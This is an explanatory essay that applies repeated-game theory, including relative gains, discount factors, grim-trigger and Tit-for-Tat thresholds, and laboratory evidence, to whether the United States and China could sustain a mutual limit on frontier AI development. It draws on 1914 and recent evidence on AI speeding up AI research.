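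An invented example shows how this can produce Grieco's k. Suppose that each point of the rival's advantage adds 5 percentage points to the chance that it will attack and win, and that defeat would cost the state 50 points. The gap of 1 in the 3–4 deal then has an expected cost of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the state gains from the deal compared with mutual breach. A state that does not care about its rival's payoff as such would refuse the deal, just as it would if its k were 2.5. If the rival could not attack without ruining itself, the expected cost would be zero, and so would k.

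Economists reason about firms in a similar way, Miller (2024) explains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. They assume that a monopolist and a competitive firm both maximise profit, and attribute their different conduct to their different markets. On Miller's reading of Powell, the dispute over whether states "really" pursue absolute or relative gains is between assumptions, and no observation can settle it. Evidence could show how strongly a state cares about a gap with its rival, and under what conditions.

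Grieco replied in a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Powell's model was constructive but left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. The objection is reasonable, because a state can use an advantage without fighting, for example to set technical standards or extract concessions. Powell's account still has the more useful implication, that k should fall when war becomes more costly. We would have no reason to expect that if k were simply part of a state's character.

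### Snidal on numbers

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that any concern states have for relative gains makes a large difference to cooperation between two states in a Prisoner's Dilemma. That concern matters much less if the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two states.

The effect of concern for relative position depends on the starting game. In the Stag Hunt that Katzke and Futerman propose for superintelligence, with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, a state that breaches alone gets 2 + 2k, so it would be tempted only if k exceeded 4. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with a cost of lost control of 5, R and T are closer together, and a k of about 0.8 is enough to turn the Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. That figure needs care because their payoffs already treat a rival's victory as a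 total loss, so adding k counts part of the same fear twice. Axelrod similarly noted that payoffs in general are supposed to include whatever concern each player has for the other's interests.

Suppose a third state stays outside the 3–4 deal and gets 1. The state that gets 3 falls one point behind its partner but moves two points ahead of the outsider. If it cares equally about its position against each rival, it gains half a point on average, so it would accept the deal whatever the value of k. In this case, staying out of a deal that other states are making leaves a state behind all of them.

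Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not rely on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, changed two other assumptions, so that states compare percentage gains and new states form when an existing one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under many conditions, concern for relative gains then still obstructs cooperation as the number of states grows.

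A more basic difficulty is that a deal to limit AI holds the partners back, whereas a trade deal helps them gain on outsiders. A country that has not signed the AI deal may therefore catch up with both partners. More players could make the United States and China more reluctant to accept a limit, at least if some third country were close enough behind to benefit. If none is, the rivalry is close to the two-state case, where Snidal agrees that relative gains do the most harm to cooperation.

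### Evidence from trade

Researchers have mostly looked for relative-gains concerns in trade. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. This fits both Powell, since an ally is less likely to use its profits for an attack, and Grieco, who expects k to be lower among long-standing allies. But allies can still worry about relative gains. Michael Mastanduno found clear signs of this concern in American policy toward Japan in the late 1980s, when Japanese industry was gaining on American industry.

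*Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger 2024) reports the same survey experiment in China and the United States, and finds that citizens of the rising power supported trade between the two countries more than citizens of the declining one. The 2022 working paper attributed the difference to worry about unequal gains, while the published version puts more weight on the rising power's growing influence over the rules of trade. The results do not easily separate these explanations, and an advantage in writing the rules is itself a kind of relative gain.

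People who only favor their own side can also look competitive. Mutz and Kim (2021), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, found that Americans chose trade policies that were best for Americans over policies that produced the largest total gain. Most decided based on whether Americans gained jobs, regardless of the effect on the trading partner. In Grieco's terms, they cared strongly about V and had a k near zero. Those who saw trade as a contest that one side must lose were more opposed to policies that helped both countries.

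Attitudes toward China have also moved quickly. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that 53 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Democrats and independents accounted for the change, while Republicans continued to favour limiting China's rise. Party loyalty therefore explains the change better than any shift in the balance of power. None of these surveys covered AI, and a government can care about relative position far more than its citizens do.

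### What would set k for AI

If Powell is right, k for AI depends first on what a lead would be worth in war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which make it hard to turn most advantages into force without suffering unacceptable losses. Better logistics or faster intelligence analysis would not change that, so k for those advantages should be low. An AI system that could disable the other side's nuclear forces would remove that obstacle, so its k should be much higher.

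The formula handles this badly because it gives every point of the gap the same weight. A rival may lose almost nothing from a small lead in AI, but it could lose everything from a decisive lead, one so large that it can no longer respond to a breach. Miller observes that a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government that thinks a decisive lead is possible will therefore worry about a small gap today mainly as a sign of where the race is going.

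Theorists usually add that states worry more about relative position when attack has the advantage over defence. However, *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a two-state model in which a greater advantage for the attacker can, under certain conditions, lead to better outcomes.

Civilian uses should lower k, because a country can benefit from its rival's medicines or cheaper software. But with general-purpose systems, a government cannot easily welcome a rival's civilian progress while fearing only its military progress. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated the two together, claiming that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain both economic and military benefits.

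The victors over Napoleon valued one another's strength as protection against France, which amounts to a k near zero or even negative. A rival's strength in AI does not protect a state against losing control of AI, unless that strength is in safety research the rival is willing to share. The shared danger of losing control matters mostly because it makes mutual racing worse for everyone. If it took 4 points from each side in a mutual race, P would fall from 1 to −3, and the state offered the smaller share of the 3–4 deal would refuse only if k exceeded 6.

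### Whether a limit would freeze or erode the American lead

American officials and analysts who reject a pause have mostly discussed one that China does not join. In May 2025, Vice President Vance was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might continue. The American Enterprise Institute's warning was also about stopping alone. Neither argument settles how a limit on both countries would affect the gap between them.

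Roussel and colleagues' model does not settle the question either, because it assumes that a mutual pause leaves the lead unchanged. In practice the effect would depend on the kind of limit. A halt to the training of more capable models would preserve the lead, at least until the country behind copied what the leader already had. A cap on capability would shrink the lead, because the country behind could keep advancing until it reached the cap, while the leader could not go beyond it.

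Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ceiling is worth 3 to each country, and a freeze is worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China. The United States expects that a race would preserve its lead and be worth 1 to itself and 0 to China. China expects that it would catch up in a race, which would then be worth 1 to each country.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
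| Racing, as each expects it to go | 1 + k | 1 |
| Ceiling | 3 | 3 |
| Freeze | 3 + k | 2 − k |

The United States always prefers the freeze to racing, but refuses the ceiling if its k is above 2. China always prefers the ceiling to racing, but refuses the freeze if its k is above 1. If both have a k of 2.5, each rejects the limit the other would accept, and they race, although either limit would have raised both countries' own payoffs.

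In this example, the United States and China fail to agree because each government believes the race will go its way. They could agree without caring any less about relative position. If both expected the American lead to last, racing would be worth −2.5 to China and the freeze −0.5, so China would take the freeze. If both expected China to catch up, racing would be worth only 1 to the United States, which would then take the ceiling.

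## Calculating how much the future must count

A state's four payoffs determine how much weight it must give to later rounds if it is to hold back in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The discount factor

The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight a player puts on a payoff one round later. A government with a yearly δ of 0.8 values a payoff of 3 next year at 2.4 now. It values the same payoff two years away at 0.8 × 0.8 × 3, or 1.92.

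δ combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a government values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the rivalry will still be going, its δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. A less patient government in a more stable rivalry could have the same δ, and the theory would expect the same behaviour from both.

The calculation also requires the value of a payoff repeated every round forever. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, derives it from the series z = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …. Multiplying z by δ gives the same series without the leading 1, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.8, z is 5, so a payoff of 3 a year forever is worth 15 now.

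### Grim trigger

Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the first breach and never again. Suppose both governments in the satellite example follow it, and one of them considers attacking this year.

If it never attacks, it gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If it attacks, it gets T this year, and from next year on both sides attack and it gets P. Those later years are worth δP/(1 − δ), because they start one year late. Holding back is at least as good if

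R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the government needs a δ of at least 2/4, or 0.50, to keep cooperating. Delaying the attack to a later year would not help, because the government would face the same comparison then.

The numerator, T − R, is the one-time gain from a breach. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later year. Only the ratio matters, so the payoffs don't need to be measured in dollars. Raising R from 3 to 4.9 would lower the required δ to 0.025. Concern for relative position raises T, which raises the required δ. In Deadlock, P is above R, so cooperation would require a δ above 1, which is impossible.

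The threat in grim trigger is believable in one respect, because once both sides are attacking every year, a government that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1. But both would do better if they agreed to stop together, and a government that expects such a truce has less to fear from attacking first.

### Tit-for-Tat

Grim trigger is also dangerous if governments make mistakes, since a single false alarm permanently ends restraint. Tit-for-Tat is milder because a violator can restore cooperation by showing restraint for one round while the other side retaliates. This gives a government two ways to exploit its rival, and Tit-for-Tat has to deter both.

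If the government attacks and keeps attacking, it gets T once and P in every later round, as under grim trigger, so the condition is again δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Or it could attack once and then make amends. It would get T this year and S next year, and R from then on. If it had never attacked, it would have got R in both years. Attacking does not pay if R + δR ≥ T + δS, which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

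With the same payoffs this is 2/3, or 0.67. Tit-for-Tat deters both kinds of breach only if δ meets the higher of the two thresholds, so here it requires more patience than grim trigger. If S were −10, however, a state would lose so much while making amends that a δ of 0.15 would deter the single attack, and Tit-for-Tat would require the same 0.50 as grim trigger.

Slantchev works through a credibility problem with Tit-for-Tat. Suppose one government attacks once and both then copy each other's last move. They take turns attacking, and the victim gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, starting with its retaliation. At a δ of 0.8, that is worth the same as a steady 2.78 a year, but the victim could get 3 a year by letting the first attack pass. Forgiving is better for the victim at every δ above 0.67, the same range in which Tit-for-Tat is supposed to deter attacks, so a violator who understood this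 might expect forgiveness.

A fixed period of retaliation avoids the problem. After any breach, both sides attack for a set number of years and then return to restraint. Neither side gains by stopping early on its own, so the threat is believable. Slantchev shows that when the gain from a breach equals the yearly loss, as it does here, one year of mutual attacks is never enough to deter a breach. Two years are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and the minimum δ falls toward 0.50 as the period lengthens.

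### When a breach takes time to discover

These formulas assume that the victim sees a breach at once and responds in the next round. If it takes k rounds before the response begins, the violator collects T in each of them. (This k counts rounds and has nothing to do with Grieco's k.) The violator's total is then T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ), and the condition for grim trigger becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

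When k = 1, this is the original condition. The table shows how a delay changes the requirement, first for the satellite payoffs and then for two governments that mind each point of a rival's lead as much as losing a point of their own.

| Rounds until the response | δ needed, own payoffs only | δ needed, with concern for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
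| 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Dividing time into shorter rounds does not change the result, which depends on the weight the government puts on the date when the response arrives. A government that weights next year at 0.8 weights next month at about 0.98, but a year's delay is then 12 rounds instead of one, and 0.98 to the 12th power is roughly 0.8. With a yearly δ of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.50, the restraint can survive a delay of about three years.

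The delay includes the time needed to confirm a breach and decide how to respond. The formula also assumes that a delayed response hurts the violator as much as an immediate one, which is false if the violator has used the delay to gain a decisive lead.

### Why enough patience does not settle the outcome

A δ above the threshold means that two states can sustain restraint, not that they will. Constant mutual breach is always stable too.

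Many other arrangements are also stable. Game theorists call this general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version. If two players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs they could reach by some pattern of moves, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. The equilibrium relies only on threats that the players would want to carry out. With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition, which lets the others reward a player for carrying out a punishment.

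In the satellite example, each government can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 a year by always attacking. Suppose that one attacks every second year, its rival never attacks, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual attacks. The first government then averages 4 a year and its rival 1.5. The rival is exploited but still does better than the 1 it could guarantee itself, and if both have a δ of 0.85, neither gains by departing from the pattern. The same calculation therefore supports this unequal arrangement as well as fair restraint.

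Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory has no mechanism for choosing among these equilibria, and says that economists usually just focus on an efficient one. Which equilibrium players reach depends on what they expect of each other, as in an experiment described in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, which give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.35. The experimenters set δ at 0.8, yet mutual breach was still an equilibrium. The paper treats communication as a way of shaping the players' expectations.

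### Known and unknown endings

If the two governments knew that their dealings would stop after exactly ten years, they would reason back from the last year and attack in every year. Patience would make no difference, because even a government with a δ of 0.99 would have no future cooperation to lose.

Now suppose that the rivalry has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each year. It still lasts ten years on average, but a government can never be sure that the current year is the last, so the reasoning no longer has a known final year to start from. The chance of an ending is included in δ, which is 0.9 for a perfectly patient government, well above 0.50.

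People often cooperate in the early rounds of a game whose length they know, which this argument does not predict. One explanation, developed by Fudenberg and Maskin, is that a player may suspect its opponent is not perfectly rational. Even a small chance of this can support cooperation in a long game, although they also show that the outcome depends on the kind of irrationality the player suspects. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) instead changes the definition of equilibrium, so that grim trigger is stable in a game of H rounds if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). For the satellite payoffs, three rounds are enough.

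Players could also put something at stake in the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies schemes in which players lose a deposit if they breach, and finds that the stake must be at least as large as the temptation in the final round, however patient the players are and however long the game lasts. In the satellite case that temptation is T − R, or 2. Two rival states would also need a third party they both trust to hold the deposits and rule on breaches, which is hard to arrange under anarchy.

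### What people do in laboratories

Experimenters cannot make a game last forever, so after each round they continue it with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. Subjects usually play many such games, each with a new partner.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices, for their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published 2018). They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs from Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, for which the grim-trigger threshold is 0.33.

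| First-round cooperation (per cent) | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, 1978 | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Estimate, first game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Estimate, seventh game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Estimate, fifteenth game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

A higher δ produced more cooperation throughout, but the effect was small until subjects had experience. The 1978 subjects played only one game for each δ, against a programmed opponent. In the later experiments, subjects whose last partner had begun by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game.

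Governments cannot play fifteen rivalries in a row with different opponents, so the estimate for the first game arguably fits them best, and δ matters least in that game. But governments have advisers, previous dealings with each other and much more time to think.

Random endings also seem to matter for the reason the theory gives. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) found significantly more cooperation in games with random endings than in games of a known, fixed length, even though the expected length was the same. But the survey cites a similar comparison, in which groups paid into a common fund, that found no difference in overall contributions, although contributions fell more sharply as a known end approached.

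The grim-trigger threshold only roughly predicts whether subjects cooperate. By the fifteenth game, 17 per cent cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold, and 53 per cent did when δ was above it and cooperation could have been stable.

Part of the explanation is that the formula assumes each player is sure the other will begin by cooperating, so it contains no S. Suppose a government with a δ of 0.8 thinks its rival will either follow grim trigger or attack every year. Against grim trigger, holding back is worth 15 and attacking is worth 9, so holding back gains 6. Against constant attack, holding back loses 1, because the government gets 0 instead of 1 in the first year. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of facing grim trigger is at least 1 in 7. At a δ of 0.55, just above the threshold, holding back gains only 0.44 against grim trigger, so the government would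 have to be about 69 per cent sure it faced grim trigger.

Repetition in effect turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Each side chooses a strategy for the whole game, and the result depends on how much each doubts the other. It now matters how much a government loses if it cooperates and its rival does not. If S, the payoff in that case, were −10, the government with a δ of 0.8 would need to be 65 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate, instead of 14 per cent. A government that thinks pausing AI alone would be a disaster likewise needs more confidence in its rival, however highly it values the future.

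Experimenters often use a stricter threshold, at which a player would hold back even if the rival was equally likely to follow grim trigger or always breach:

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the risk-dominance threshold is 0.60. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, analysed 161 laboratory sessions, including most of those in the survey. Average cooperation was 10.5 per cent when δ was below the grim-trigger threshold, 18.6 per cent when it was between the two thresholds, where cooperation was already possible in equilibrium, and 53.6 per cent when it was above both.

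Even the stricter threshold predicts individual cases badly. Dal Bó and Fréchette report two groups who played with a δ of 0.875, above both thresholds for each group. In the first round of the seventh game, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in one group but only about a third did in the other, where the loss from cooperating alone was about ten times as large. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated very long sessions with a model of how people learn. Cooperation was low when δ was below the stricter threshold and high when δ was far above it. In between, cooperation after 10,000 games ranged from 0 to 79 per cent, depending on chance events such as which partners the simulated players met.

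The strategies in the formulas are at least ones that people use. Always breaching, grim trigger and Tit-for-Tat account for most play in the survey. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from new experiments with δ between 0.50 and 0.95. Simple learning algorithms playing the same games cooperated less than humans did in all 12 versions. So players who face the same payoffs and δ can still behave differently, depending on how they learn.

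Unlike most subjects in these experiments, governments can talk before they act. The economist Maximilian Andres proposes a separate critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose their strategies. Where its predictions differed from those of the usual thresholds, the cooperation Andres observed in the laboratory matched the new threshold's predictions.

### Working through a rivalry

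An analyst can apply this to two rival states in five steps. The example is a limit on training the most capable AI models, with invented numbers.

1. *Choose the length of a round.* It should be about the shortest time in which a state could notice a breach and respond. Say that it is six months.
2. *Estimate the payoffs for each state.* Only the ratios between the differences matter, so it is enough to ask how large the gain from a breach would be compared with the loss in each later round, and how bad it would be to comply alone. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.
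3. *Estimate δ.* Multiply the state's patience by the chance that the rivalry will continue for another round with similar stakes, which is especially hard to judge for AI. With 0.95 for patience and 0.90 for continuation, δ is 0.855.
4. *Compare δ with the threshold.* Include the delay, and check how sure the state would have to be that its rival will comply. If a hidden training run would take two years to come to light, k is 4 and the threshold is 0.84.
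5. *Vary the guesses.* Change each doubtful number and see whether the answer changes.

The last column of the table shows how confident a state would need to be that its rival will follow grim trigger rather than breach from the start. It assumes both states take equally long to discover a breach.

| Guess | δ | δ needed | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess, response after two years | 0.86 | 0.84 | 77% |
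| Temptation higher (T = 6) | 0.86 | 0.88 | None is enough |
| Continuation less likely (0.85 a round) | 0.81 | 0.84 | None is enough |
| Response after one year | 0.86 | 0.71 | 23% |
| Response after one year, T = 6, continuation 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 57% |

On the starting guess, the restraint barely passes, and a slightly stronger temptation or a slightly lower chance of continuation makes it fail. Halving the time to a response makes the restraint much more robust, so that it holds even when both worse guesses apply at once, although a state would still have to think its rival more likely than not to comply.

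The analyst should then repeat the calculation for the other state, whose payoffs and patience may be quite different. A restraint needs both states to hold back, so whether it can last depends on the state with the less favourable result.

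## Checking whether the rivalry will go on with similar stakes

In most rivalries, the probability that the game will continue is close to 1, so it hardly affects a government's discount factor. Forecasters disagree widely about that probability for the rivalry over frontier AI.

### Long horizons and regular stakes

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane name four factors that make the shadow of the future effective. Two are how reliably and how quickly each side learns what the other has done. The others are long horizons, meaning the players expect to go on dealing with each other, and regular stakes, meaning no single round matters far more than the rest.

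Stakes can vary from year to year even when rivals have a long horizon. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.9, a government that sets off lasting mutual breach loses 2 a year from next year on, which is worth 18 today. In an ordinary year it gains only 2 by breaching, so it complies. In a year when T, the payoff for breaching while the rival complies, rose above 21, it would breach even if it had always complied before.

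Oye also sets a stricter requirement, that no round change the structure of the later game. Oye thinks states nearly always expect further dealings, except perhaps in a global nuclear war, but calls this second requirement "quite restrictive." A surprise attack violates it when attackers have the advantage, because the attack changes what each side can do afterwards. Yearly military budgets mostly meet it, because a government that spends more this year gains a little strength, its rival can match the increase, and both face much the same choice next year.

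Monetary systems show a similar contrast. Under a gold-exchange standard, governments hold foreign currencies as reserves, so a country that devalues can suddenly cut the value of its partners' reserves. A partner that fears this can sell its holdings first, which it can also do only once. Under floating rates with small reserves, a government that pushes its currency down causes no large one-time loss. Both cases involve currency policy, but only the floating system resembles a repeated game.

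### When the game may end anyway

Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's and sees a 30 per cent chance each year that the game will end. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665. The game can end even if both states survive because, as Oye notes, a change in its structure also interrupts the stream of future benefits.

The table applies this to some of the thresholds already calculated for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column shows how high the yearly chance of an ending can get before each restraint can no longer hold.

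| Restraint | δ needed | Does 0.665 suffice? | Highest chance of an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.50 | Yes | 47% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.67 | Barely not | just under 30% |
| Grim trigger, response after two years | 0.71 | No | 26% |
| Grim trigger, each point of the rival's lead minded as much as a point lost | 0.78 | No | 18% |

More patience would help very little. Even a perfectly patient government would have a δ of only 0.70.

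This calculation assumes that the two states' actions don't affect whether or when the game ends, and that an earlier breach doesn't affect how they fare afterwards. The situation is more dangerous if a breach could end the game in the violator's favour.

### 1914

By 1914 the machine gun, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes many of them. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm." Emile Driant, a French deputy, said in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. During the July 1914 crisis, the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the German General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

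Some Germans also expected victory to settle matters for good. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a popular military writer, said in 1911 that France "must be annihilated once and for all as a great power." Bernhard von Bülow, who later became chancellor, thought in 1887 that a defeat could leave Russia "unable to stand up for twenty-five years." A country without an army for a generation could not punish the violator later. At a yearly δ of 0.9, the years beyond the first 25 make up only 7 per cent of the value of the future, so such a victory would be almost as good as a permanent one.

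Germany also came to see continued peace as less valuable. Bethmann Hollweg wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on the family estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. A government that expects R to shrink has less to lose from a breach. Van Evera calls this a window, a period in which a state can still win a war that it expects to lose later.

The stakes were irregular too. In an ordinary month, a government could take a day to consult its allies and lose almost nothing. But on 29 July the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The next day the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse."

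On Van Evera's account, leaders overestimated how easy it would be to conquer a neighbour, and this belief shortened the shadow of the future even though the state of military technology did not support it. Van Evera's *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914* adds that Europeans exaggerated the economic value of empire and thought war itself beneficial. Both beliefs would have raised T even in a game with a long future.

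Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects much of this. Lieber argues that newer evidence strongly suggests German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Jack Snyder replied the next year in Snyder and Lieber's *Correspondence* (2008).

If Lieber is right, the July deadlines explain little about Germany's decision. The belief that victory would end the contest could still explain it, because a long war can also be decisive. But a government that knowingly accepted a long war to gain dominance may have preferred it to the existing peace, which would make the game Deadlock. The quotations show that some leaders saw little future to lose, but not how much this belief contributed to the war.

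### A breach that might win for good

The chance of a decisive lead can be added to the calculation. Take T, R and P of 5, 3 and 1 and a δ of 0.9. A government that always holds back gets 3 a year, worth 30 in all. A government that breaches gets 5 this year. After that, it has a probability q of gaining a decisive lead, with a present value of W. Otherwise the rival retaliates and both get 1 a year, which is worth 9 from next year on. The breach is therefore worth

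5 + qW + (1 − q) × 9 = 14 + q(W − 9),

and it pays when q(W − 9) exceeds 16.

| Value of the lead (W) | Breach pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 45 | 44% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 8% |

If W is 45, the winner keeps getting 5 every year, as though the rival never learned to retaliate. If W is 200, winning is worth about 22 a year, more than seven times the payoff from mutual restraint. Someone who believes that the winner of an AI race would dominate every other country might think even 200 is too low.

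In the ordinary game, enough patience makes restraint worthwhile, but it hardly helps here because a patient government also cares more about the later years of its own dominance. If δ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 and the lead's annual value stayed the same, the chance of success needed to justify a breach would rise only from 44 to 49 per cent for the smaller lead and from 8 to 9 per cent for the larger one.

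Fear of disaster can be a stronger deterrent. Suppose W, the value of a decisive lead, is 200, and a government thinks a breach would bring a 20 per cent chance of that lead and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the AI system. The government no longer gains from a breach if it values losing control at −213 or less. A loss somewhat greater than the prize is therefore enough to deter it, even though it thinks the prize is twice as likely.

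The formula leaves out a government's fear that if it holds back, its rival may make the same calculation and go ahead. The government could then lose far more than the S of 0 in the ordinary game. Restraint can still survive in a game that changes as it goes on, as it does in one model of AI development.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether AI could produce such a lead depends largely on whether AI systems can take over the work of improving AI. If they can, a country slightly ahead might pull away quickly.

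The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

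The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

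Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires the company's overall progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

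In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50 per cent chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

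If AI that surpasses top experts ended the repeated game, their range would imply a roughly 31 to 60 per cent chance each year that the game ends. With a patience of 0.95, δ would lie between about 0.38 and 0.65. Even simple grim trigger, which needs a δ of at least 0.50, would fail over much of that range.

That result is weaker than it looks. Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's assessment more than on any other source, so their forecast adds little independent evidence. They have also expected progress too soon before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but a limit that both states kept would be a deliberate slowdown and could postpone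 the event that threatens the limit.

### Small gaps and indecisive leads

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's position has since become less clear, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

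China is also close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

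A gap of a few months is reassuring only if it stays small. If the leader doubled its pace of improvement while its rival's stayed the same, a three-month gap would grow within a year to 15 months of progress at the old pace. These comparisons also cover only public models, so they may miss a lead that a company keeps to itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first company or state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might not gain a decisive lead. They use "AGI" for AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Progress may come in many steps, none of them decisive, so a state that is one or two steps ahead of its rival might need to be 15 ahead to gain such a lead. Slow progress in robotics may also limit how quickly a leader could turn better AI into large numbers of weapons. Catching up may be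 easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a laggard can train its systems on the outputs of the leader's.

They add that a laggard could steal the leader's model weights, since AI companies could not then stop a determined state and would struggle to become secure within months. They also cite two dangers raised by Katzke and Futerman that could each leave no state with the lead: an attack on the leading project and loss of control over its AI.

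These are all reasons to think a decisive lead is less likely, but only some are reasons to think the rivalry is more likely to continue. Gradual progress and theft would keep the two states close enough to respond to each other's breaches. Bombed data centres or an uncontrolled AI system would end the repeated game without either state winning. A government worried about those outcomes would have both a low q and a low δ.

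Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with invented payoffs, which they use only to rank the outcomes. The last column gives the result of applying the grim-trigger formula to those payoffs.

| View of an AI race | T | R | P | S | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Allowing for the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Also doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

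They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly correct because racing and restraint now have the same payoff against a rival that holds back. But racing still has the higher payoff against a rival that races, so in a single round any doubt about the rival would make racing the better choice for a government.

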